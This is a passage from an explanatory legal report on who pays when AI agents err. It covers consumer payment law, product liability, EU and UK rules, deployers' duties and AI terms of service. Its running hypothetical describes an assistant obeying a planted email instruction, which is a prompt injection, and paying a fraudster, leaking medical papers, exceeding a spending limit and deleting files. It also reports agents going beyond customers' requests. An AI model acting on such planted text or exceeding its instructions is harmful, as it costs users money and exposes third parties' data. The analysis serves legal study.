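The CFPB could settle much of this by adding a comment to Regulation E, but it shows little sign of doing so. Venable (2026), a law firm, found few new consumer protections on the bureau's agenda in July and noted that the bureau had withdrawn many guidance documents since 2025. States have been more active. California is examining whether large banks unfairly make customers bear losses caused by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

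No court or agency appears to have decided how Regulation E treats an agent's payment. Eliaszadeh told Jaupi in August that none had, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers still expect the question to reach the courts. The first cases may depend on evidence as much as on definitions, since a bank can see what an agent spent but not what the user allowed. Signed payment records could help show what the user allowed.

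At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney proposed instead that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). American payment law has no such general rule, so to recover the $4,800 from the provider, Maya would have to show that it broke its contract, built the assistant carelessly or supplied a defective product.

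## What developers owe for a defective or carelessly built agent

Maya can sue the company behind her assistant for negligence, meaning carelessness, or for supplying a defective product. Neither claim depends on the terms of service, so she can also sue a model developer she has no agreement with, and her sister can bring both claims too. The claims developed around injuries and damaged property, so they are weaker when someone only loses money, which is the more likely harm from a household agent.

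### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and by doing so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. Courts can use the Hand formula to judge whether the company did too little. The company holds much of the evidence, such as what its tests found and which precautions it considered and dropped.

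Under product liability law, a company can be liable for supplying a defective product even if it was careful. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect is a fault in every copy, and in many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The third kind is the lack of an adequate warning.

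AI models don't fit these categories neatly. Every user of a model has the same copy, so a fault looks like a design defect, but nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) makes a case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A claimant would then not have to propose a better design, which is hard to do for a large language model.

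Herbosch thinks courts can resolve most of the other difficulties under existing law, including proof of causation. Maya may be unable to prove that a better model would have ignored the planted email. But patients who sue doctors often can't be sure that better treatment would have cured them, and courts have found ways to decide those cases.

### Whether a known error rate is a defect

In the tests of Claude Fable 5, planted instructions succeeded in 0.41% of attempts, or about one in 244. Whether that rate makes the agent defective depends partly on how serious the errors are and whether the maker could have made them rarer or less harmful at a reasonable cost. Most people would call a car defective if its brakes failed once in 244 uses, but they would not usually say that about a medicine that gave one patient in 244 a rash, provided it did more good than harm and the leaflet mentioned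 the rash.

On that basis, Maya's best claim concerns the ordinary software around the model. In version A, a program that compared payees, amounts and reference numbers would have caught the second payment. In version C, the payment tool could have enforced her limit. Both are cheap alternative designs, and her lawyer can explain them without explaining the model.

It is harder to call a model defective for obeying planted text, because no developer can yet build one that never does. A product is not defective just because a better one exists, so it would not be enough for Maya to show that a rival model obeys such text less often. She would do better to argue that a provider who knew the model could be fooled this way should not have let it pay a new payee without her approval.

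If the provider advertised that the assistant "always asks before spending", users would reasonably stop checking their payments. An assistant that asks only most of the time would then be less safe than they were entitled to expect. In the United States, a misleading advertisement may also give Maya a claim under state consumer protection law, under which people can often recover lost money.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

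The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the software's developer as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Warnings don't excuse an otherwise defective product, so small print saying that the assistant "may make mistakes" would not protect the provider.

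According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Assistants on sale in the EU before then stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product and did not list data among the things it protected. The older directive may therefore apply to OpenAI's dots, which reached Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December.

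An update can bring an older assistant under the new rules if the update is a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and either increase the risk or change the hazard. Giving a mail assistant the power to make payments might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not. The directive works through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December. If a state is late, its consumers can't normally sue a company under the directive itself.

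The new rules on evidence would help Maya a good deal. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the provider fails to comply, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. The court must also presume this if she shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, or that the assistant did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage.

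Even full logs may not show why a model acted as it did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Maya only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The directive does not itself require anyone to keep logs, so a missing logging function leads to a presumption of defect only where another law requires logging, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems.

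A fraudster's involvement doesn't reduce a provider's liability for a defective product. The provider also can't use AI's unpredictability as a defence, because the directive's preamble holds a manufacturer responsible for harmful behaviour if it designed a product able to develop unexpected behaviour. Most member states allow a defence if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but prompt injection is too well known for that defence to apply. Under Article 15, no contract, including the terms of service, can limit or exclude liability to the injured person.

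### Photographs but not bank balances

Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The table covers the case in which the new rules apply to Maya's assistant and she can prove a defect.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Version A: second payment of €1,500 | No, it is pure economic loss |
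| Version B: €1,900 sent to a fraudster | No, it is pure economic loss |
| Version B: sister's medical papers leaked | Not by itself, though medically recognised psychological harm would count |
| Version C: €4,800 paid without asking | No, it is pure economic loss |
| Version D: family photographs deleted | Yes, with conditions |

Her lawyer looks unlikely to succeed by arguing that a bank balance is property or data. The preamble expressly excludes pure economic loss, and the bank's records are not corrupt, since they correctly show a payment that took place. The sister may have a separate claim under data protection law, which the directive does not affect.

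The photographs are covered, but Maya could still receive very little. If she has a backup or can download the files again for free, she has suffered no material loss. If she also used the photographs for work, even occasionally, she can't claim at all. The directive entitles her to the cost of recovering them, but she gets money for their sentimental value only where national law allows it. A court may also reduce or refuse the award because she switched approvals off.

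The distinction between data and money can produce odd results. If the assistant deleted a file holding the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet worth €4,800, Maya could probably recover the €4,800, because the directive covers all material losses that result from destroyed data. She could not recover it if the assistant sent the same cryptocurrency to a stranger.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with some of the uncovered losses. It was meant to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, for any damage that national law compensates. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims for money lost through a developer's negligence still depend on national law. French courts generally compensate pure economic loss, while German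 courts mostly don't. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for EU legislation after recent incidents with agents, some of them during testing.

It is doubtful whether British product liability law, which still follows the 1985 directive, covers downloaded software. But the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives Maya a more direct claim over the photographs. If digital content that a trader supplied under a contract damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented this, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. The Act doesn't provide the same remedy for money sent to the wrong person.

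### Suing over lost money in the United States

American negligence law has a similar gap. Under the economic loss rule, a person usually cannot recover damages for negligence if the loss is purely financial. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not sue the gas company for negligence over lost income alone.

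One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can cost a huge number of people money, with no obvious point at which to cut off liability. That is a weak reason for refusing Maya's claim, because she lost a definite sum from her own account. Another reason is that people who have a contract should settle their financial losses under it. This applies better to Maya and the provider, although the provider wrote their contract. States make exceptions, for instance where the parties have a special relationship, but Maya could not count on qualifying for an exception.

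Product liability law mostly excludes pure economic loss as well, and a claimant may first have to show that software is a product. The American Law Institute's restatement defines products mainly as tangible things. In 2020 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an algorithm advising judges on whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to the extent that they concerned the design of its app and not the ideas in its conversations. That distinction would help Maya, since she is complaining about a payment.

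California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. A defendant can normally escape liability if an independent event broke the chain between its carelessness and the harm. An analysis for the state legislature warned that developers might describe an AI's own decision as such an event.

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the law "narrow but targeted", which seems right. In version C, the provider could not defend itself by saying that the assistant had decided to pay. The provider could still blame Maya's instructions, and the law gives her no new right to recover lost money.

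### Bills in Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe. That makes gaps in existing law more important, and Stanciuc reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go beyond their instructions.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would settle the dispute over software by classifying AI systems as products. Under the bill's text, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, a claimant alleging defective design would have to show that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. Claimants would have four years to sue, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill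 went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Newer proposals focus on people outside the contract. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would impose civil and criminal liability on both developers and operators for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers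 say*).

If "third party" has its usual meaning, the SAFE AI and CLAIM drafts could help Maya's sister but would do little for Maya. There is a case for protecting the sister first, because she never chose the assistant and could not have protected herself. But users would still bear the most common household loss, the loss of their own money.

### Model developer or agent provider

When different companies supply the model and the agent, each will be tempted to blame the other. Under the EU directive, the model is a component of the agent if the agent provider built it in. The agent provider is liable for a defective agent even if the fault lies in the model, and the model developer is also liable if the model was defective. The model developer has a defence if the fault came from the agent's design or the agent provider's instructions.

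The provider would therefore normally be responsible if the agent had no safeguard on payments. If the model followed planted instructions far more often than its developer had claimed, both companies could be liable.

Liability is then joint and several, meaning that the claimant can collect the full amount from either company. If restoring Maya's photographs costs €1,000 and the agent provider has gone bankrupt, she can claim all of it from the model developer. The companies divide the cost between themselves afterwards. Maya does not have to work out which of them made the mistake, but she still has to show that each company she sues supplied something defective.

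The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, proposes a similar arrangement in a model bill for American states. The bill would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) as its manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Each company's share of the liability would depend on how much it contributed to the harm. The bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its business customers. Without such a rule, a large developer could make a small agent provider pay for faults that only the developer can fix.

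### Free and open-source agents

If Maya uses OpenClaw, there may be no agent provider to sue. The EU directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository doesn't count as placing it on the market, and the preamble treats supply by non-profit organisations as non-commercial in principle. The exemption doesn't apply if the supplier charges for the software or takes personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

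She could still sue a company that built OpenClaw into a product it sold to her, because that company is liable for defects in the free code. If she installed OpenClaw herself and connected a commercial model, the model developer is the most likely defendant. But she would have to show that the model was defective, and the developer could reply that the missing spending check should have been built into the agent, not the model.

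She could in principle sue the volunteers for negligence, but she would have to identify who was careless, and the volunteers may have little money. American product liability law would rarely apply to them, because it generally covers businesses that sell or distribute products. The loss often falls on the user, who chose the agent, installed it and set its permissions.

The exemption makes sense because volunteers earn nothing from the software and can't raise its price to cover claims, so liability might stop them from publishing. That argument is weaker for an agent with access to a bank account than for a free photo editor, and it doesn't help Maya's sister, who didn't choose to use free software.

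### Developers' replies

Developers can argue that the user misused the agent. That is fair if Maya disabled a safeguard after a clear warning, and in the EU her negligence can reduce her compensation. But the safety people can reasonably expect also depends on foreseeable misuse, including ordinary lapses of concentration. A provider that lets users turn off approvals should expect people to do so, and should therefore still keep deleted files recoverable.

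Developers can also say that nobody can test every set-up. With more than 4,000 apps, a dot has about 16 million possible routes for a fault in one service to cause a loss in another. This is a strong answer to a claim that the developer should have predicted a particular combination, but a weak one to version C, because a spending limit in the payment tool works the same way wherever the instruction came from.

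The most serious objection to developer liability is its cost. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Developers that have to pay for every error might also make their agents ask for approval too often to be useful. Herbosch notes that some of AI's benefits go to people who neither supply nor use it. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may hold back products that would do more good than harm. This is a reason to limit liability to losses that reasonable precautions would have prevented, but it doesn't excuse a developer that leaves out a cheap check on payments.

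Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would go further and shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the bill would keep the usual malpractice standards for doctors, lawyers and other professionals, who would still have to exercise their own judgement. Trading disclosure for legal protection makes some sense when the user is a doctor who can read the documentation and check an answer before relying on it, but Maya can't do either when her assistant pays a bill overnight.

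## What a business owes when it puts an agent to work

Maya might prefer to leave the household bills to her accountant. The accounting firm is then the deployer, and Maya is its client. The firm picks an AI assistant, connects it to her mailbox, files and current account, and decides what it may do without asking. Maya tells the firm to check with her before paying more than $2,000, but she may not know that software is doing the work.

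### What changes when an accountant runs the assistant

Maya now has a contract with a business that she chose, pays and can easily find. The contract helps most if she loses money, because a claim for breach of contract covers that loss even where product liability and negligence law don't. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to serve consumers with reasonable care and skill, and the business can't contract out of that duty. American clients can sue accountants for professional negligence, in many states even if they lost only money.

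A firm that pays Maya's bills, unlike the software, can legally be her agent. If it is, it must stay within the authority she gave it. In version C, the firm paid $4,800 against her instructions, so it owes her the resulting loss, however carefully it chose the assistant.

In version A, Maya may have to show that the firm was careless. This shouldn't be hard, since checking whether a bill has already been paid is ordinary bookkeeping. In version D, someone at the firm switched approvals off, so the firm can't argue that Maya accepted the risk. In version B, the firm let one assistant read emails from strangers, open private files and make payments, although paying bills didn't require access to medical papers.

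Her position with an American bank is clearer but no better, because an accounting firm is a "person" to whom she gave access to her account. In versions A and C, the bank will probably owe her nothing, and she has to recover the money from the firm, which may at least have professional insurance.

### The airline and its chatbot

A firm in this position may want to blame the software, much as Air Canada tried to do in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

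Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline said it gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for more than 1,600 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

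Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed this up as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and accounts of the case often attribute that wording to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website.

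Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Unlike most negligence claims, it often covers purely financial loss. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

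The decision has limited weight as a precedent because, as Business Law Today acknowledges, the tribunal is not a court. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving no evidence about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it didn't produce. A business that could prove it had tested its system carefully might do better. But a court seems very unlikely to let an accounting firm deny responsibility for its own assistant, especially when the assistant has made a payment and not just given bad advice.

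### When the supplier is liable too

Even if the accounting firm is liable, Maya may want to sue the assistant's provider, for instance because the firm has no money. *Mobley v. Workday*, the California case about software that screens job applicants, is the main American test of whether a supplier can be liable as its customer's agent.

Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied to employers that used it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't sufficiently alleged that the company finds employees for employers. But she let him argue that it was the employers' agent. According to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing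 them to interview.

In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the age claims on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect applicants from practices that merely have an unequal effect, as HR Dive reports, but the judge refused to dismiss the claim. In a June 2026 ruling on another motion to dismiss, the court let Mobley's side argue that the software may treat gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to FMG Law. Duane Morris, another law firm, stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits, so the court has not decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated.

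Lin's reasoning could fit Maya's accountant, because a firm that lets a provider's software decide which bills to pay has arguably delegated a traditional accounting function to the provider. But *Mobley* involved three federal statutes that each expressly define "employer" to include an employer's agents. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites all three. No comparable statute covers a bill paid twice. Even if a court extended Lin's reasoning to that case, Maya could sue the provider too, but the firm would remain liable.

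### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong, mainly for providers and deployers. The definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text. A provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity".

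Maya is therefore not a deployer when she runs an assistant for her household, but her accountant is. If Maya works for herself and has the assistant send out her invoices, she probably becomes a deployer too.

Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a risk covered by the Act, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

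An assistant that pays household bills does not appear to be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including marking exams, sorting job applications, scoring people for credit and running safety components of critical infrastructure. Handling somebody's money is not by itself on the list, so the accountant will probably not have these duties even when they start to apply.

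They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, the standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The table shows the current timetable.

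| Rules | Apply from | Effect on the accountant's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025, with a further ban on "nudification" apps from December 2026 | None in ordinary use |
| AI literacy | February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 | The firm must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Duties for the model developer only |
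| Transparency | August 2026 | The provider must design the assistant so that people who deal with it directly know it is AI, unless that is obvious |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act | December 2027 | None, unless the firm uses the assistant for one of them |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 | None |

A deployer also takes on a provider's duties under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the accounting firm used its bill-paying assistant to sort job applications for a client, it could become the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool. What counts as a substantial modification is less clear, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines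 on it.

The AI Act does not give Maya a right to compensation. Its logging requirement does not help her under the Product Liability Directive either, because her assistant is not high-risk.

### Who answers for the sister's medical papers

An assistant that reads Maya's mailbox also reads what other people have written to her. The AI Act leaves data protection law unchanged, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies in the EU, and the UK has a similar law. The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf.

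If Maya runs the assistant herself, the GDPR probably doesn't apply to her, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. The exemption doesn't cover a company that supplies the means of handling the data. Lawyers could argue about whether the provider is a controller or a processor when its user is exempt, but it must keep the data secure either way. If the provider uses the messages for its own purposes, such as training models, it is a controller for that use.

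The roles are easier to assign in the accountant's case. The firm is a controller, and the provider is normally its processor. The firm needs a lawful basis for handling other people's messages, has to meet stricter conditions for health data, and may not use more data than its task requires. Paying household bills hardly requires the sister's medical papers, so the firm had probably broken the law by giving the assistant access to all of Maya's files, even before the planted email arrived.

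Once the firm learns of the leak, it normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. It must also tell the sister if the leak puts her at high risk, which it surely does when a fraudster has her medical papers. These notifications only help if the firm notices the leak.

The sister can claim compensation from the firm for financial loss and distress, even though she has no contract with it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had stolen personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage and that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, so the firm can't escape liability merely by blaming the fraudster. The provider is also liable if it failed to meet its own duties as a processor or went against the firm's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage,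 the sister can claim the full amount from either.

American law gives the sister less protection. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it would not normally apply to Maya or her accountant. The sister would mostly have to rely on state privacy and negligence law.

### Official advice in Britain and Singapore

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) in March. It says a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA expects businesses to test their agents, have people check the agents' decisions, and fix problems quickly. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI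 agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is. A business that breaks that law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides the work more finely, among model developers, platform providers, system providers, suppliers of tools, deployers and end users. Under its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), launched in January and revised in May, deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. IMDA advises them to agree with each supplier on who is responsible for matters such as security and data protection, and to reconsider using the agent if gaps remain. The framework is voluntary, but organisations are still legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework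 For Agentic AI*.

IMDA also wants deployers to divide responsibility internally, and gives an example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft parts of internal reports. A named owner is responsible for the use of the system, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and staff must check each draft before using it. Maya's accountant may have to do all four jobs alone.

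Some of IMDA's advice is specific enough to use against a careless firm. It warns against using unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and against giving a single agent unrestricted access. An accountant who connected unmodified OpenClaw to clients' mailboxes, files and bank accounts would be ignoring both warnings. The advice doesn't bind courts, but a court could consider it when deciding what a reasonable firm would have done.

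The two regulators differ on what to expect of customers. IMDA suggests that a deployer might ask users to double-check all the information an agent gives them. That is hard to reconcile with *Moffatt*, in which the customer didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the airline's own website. The CMA expects the business to check the agent's work, which makes more sense for Maya, who is paying the firm to handle her bills.

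### Answering for a model the firm cannot inspect

Businesses can fairly object that they are held responsible for models they cannot inspect. An accounting firm can see that its AI agent paid a fraudster, but it may be unable to find out why. IMDA acknowledges that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control. It recommends asking suppliers to disclose how they handle data and to provide logs of what the agent did. If a supplier refuses, IMDA suggests looking for another product or keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

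A large bank can insist on such terms, but a three-person accounting firm usually has to take the standard product. The AI Act doesn't help the firm much either, because it requires providers to give deployers detailed instructions only for high-risk systems.

None of this is a good reason to leave the loss with Maya. Employers can't know everything their employees are thinking either, and the firm doesn't need to understand the model to cap payments or block its access to medical papers. The firm also chose the assistant and earns money from using it.

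The objection is stronger in a dispute between the firm and its provider. If the firm took sensible precautions and the model still obeyed a planted instruction, the developers were probably better placed to prevent the loss and should bear at least part of it. But the firm may have trouble making them pay, because the Product Liability Directive protects only individuals. The firm would mostly depend on its contract with the provider, and such contracts often leave the risk with the customer.

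## What terms of service say about agents' actions

The accounting firm's contract with its provider will usually be a set of terms of service, a standard agreement that a supplier writes and a customer accepts without negotiating. Maya also accepts such terms when she signs up for an assistant and when she opens online banking. Most terms of service leave the customer to bear the cost of an agent's mistake, and in November 2026 several large American banks added wording that explicitly applies this rule to AI agents. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses, but a company will usually rely on them when a customer first complains.

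### What users of AI products agree to

Consumer terms for AI products generally make users responsible for what they ask for and what they do with the result. The terms offer the service "as is", without warranties (promises about quality), and cap the damages the provider might have to pay. Some include an indemnity, which requires the user to cover the provider's costs if someone else makes a claim. Some require disputes to be decided by a private arbitrator instead of a court.

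The table compares the general American consumer terms that applied to three products in April 2026.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the terms | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 22 May 2024 |
| Who answers for what happens | The user, who must check output before relying on it | The user, for her inputs and for actions Claude takes | The user, for activity in her account |
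| Warranties | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None ("as is") |
| Cap on damages | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more |
| Indemnity owed by the user | Only if the user is a business | Yes | Only if the user is a business |
| Arbitration | Yes, unless the user opts out within 30 days | No, the courts in San Francisco decide | No, the courts in Santa Clara County decide |

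Anthropic's terms deal with agents most directly, because they cover actions as well as text. OpenAI's general terms focus on "output", a word that describes text better than it describes a bank transfer, so Maya's lawyer might argue that they don't make her responsible for a payment. But these terms are older than dots and ChatGPT Wallet, and a company can add special terms for a new product.

The caps are low compared with what an agent can lose. Suppose Maya pays $20 a month for her assistant and proves that the provider owes her the $1,900 from version B. She has paid $240 over the past year, so she could collect at most $240 under the ChatGPT or Gemini terms and $120 under the Claude terms, leaving her at least $1,660 short. On a free plan, the limits would be $100 for ChatGPT and Claude and $200 for Gemini.

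The indemnity could cost Maya more than the cap does. In version B, her sister might sue the provider over the medical papers. The sister has not accepted any terms, so no cap limits her claim. But if the provider were Anthropic, it could use the indemnity to ask Maya to pay for a leak she neither caused nor knew about, because her sister's claim arose from Maya's use of the service.

The 10 April 2026 consumer terms for Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, put its use at the user's sole risk and cap damages at $100 or the fees paid, whichever is more. They also prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect a person's safety, well-being, or legal or material rights. If Maya's assistant ran on Grok and paid $4,800 without asking her, xAI could argue that she had broken the terms by letting it make such a decision, and she would reply that she had told it to ask.

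### Business agreements, and whether a provider is anyone's agent

Businesses agree to different terms than consumers do. OpenAI's Services Agreement, also dated 1 January 2026, covers companies that give ChatGPT to their staff or build products on OpenAI's models. It says that OpenAI and the customer are "independent contractors" and that neither is the other's legal agent. xAI's enterprise terms contain a similar clause. Maya's accountant would therefore have trouble arguing that the AI provider was acting as the firm's agent and owed the firm an agent's duties.

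Business customers get some protection that consumers don't. For example, OpenAI promises to cover them if somebody claims that its services infringe a copyright or patent. That helps a company publishing AI-written text, but not an accounting firm whose assistant has paid a fraudster.

The consumer terms have no clause denying that the provider is the user's agent. Researchers who compared the terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 sorted such agreements into four groups:

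- those that expressly deny any agency or fiduciary relationship;
- those that say nothing about the relationship but shift the risk to the user;
- those that do neither;
- those in which the provider accepts defined duties, such as loyalty, care or confirming actions with the user.

The terms for all four consumer products shifted risk without denying agency, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. Only the business agreements expressly denied agency. The two kinds of document are easy to confuse. The researchers themselves first attributed OpenAI's business clause to its consumer terms and had to correct the error.

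This leaves room to argue that a provider running a shopping assistant for consumers is legally the consumers' agent, but it doesn't make the argument strong, because a company does not accept fiduciary duties merely by failing to deny them. The comparison also covered only four large developers. A smaller company that builds an agent on one of their models writes its own customer agreement, and it could promise to refund payments that exceed a user's limit even though the model developer makes no such promise.

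### Six services from a European consumer's side

European consumers often receive separate versions of these terms, but these share many features with the American ones. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined what a consumer in the EU has to accept to use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, the French service Le Chat or the Chinese service DeepSeek. They collected 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025 and left out business accounts.

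Two people separately read each service's terms and answered the same 59 questions, recording what the terms stated and not their opinions of it. Across the six services, their answers differed in 86 cases, about a quarter of the total, including 24 for Copilot and only two for Le Chat. A team member who had worked with legal terms before then reviewed the documents with each pair until they agreed. If trained readers with a list of questions miss or misread that much, a user who just wants to finish signing up is unlikely to do better.

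None of the six services clearly described what it would do for the user or gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy. All six disclaimed warranties, even for paying users. The companies promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms but could change the service itself without notice. For a user who has connected a bank account, a change to the service may matter much more than a change to the terms.

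Pandit and colleagues also found that the terms make users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, although users have no information about how the model works and no control over it. Users whose outputs break the rules can lose their accounts. Pandit and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 providers by Edwards and colleagues, which found that users unconditionally bore the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content.

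Both studies are mainly about services that produce text and images. A user can read a paragraph before sending it to anyone, which makes it more reasonable to hold her responsible for it. But when an agent pays a bill overnight, the money leaves her account before she sees the payment.

### October 2026: banks keep agents out

Banks did not need special terms while few customers used agents, but that changed after Meta launched Muse in September. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes how three of the largest American banks responded within weeks.

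JPMorgan Chase announced on its third-quarter results call that it would block outside agents from customers' accounts until the tools it is building to protect customers are ready. It warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can share read-only data through approved companies.

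Morgan Stanley began blocking agents too, Axios reported on 22 October (Mills, 2026). Most banks already allowed agents read-only access, similar to the access they give budgeting apps, or were moving towards it.

### Security, and cheap deposits

The main reason the banks give publicly is security. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent or the agent has got into the account some other way. Some agents had contacted call centres, and others had taken steps that seemed to go beyond what the customer asked for.

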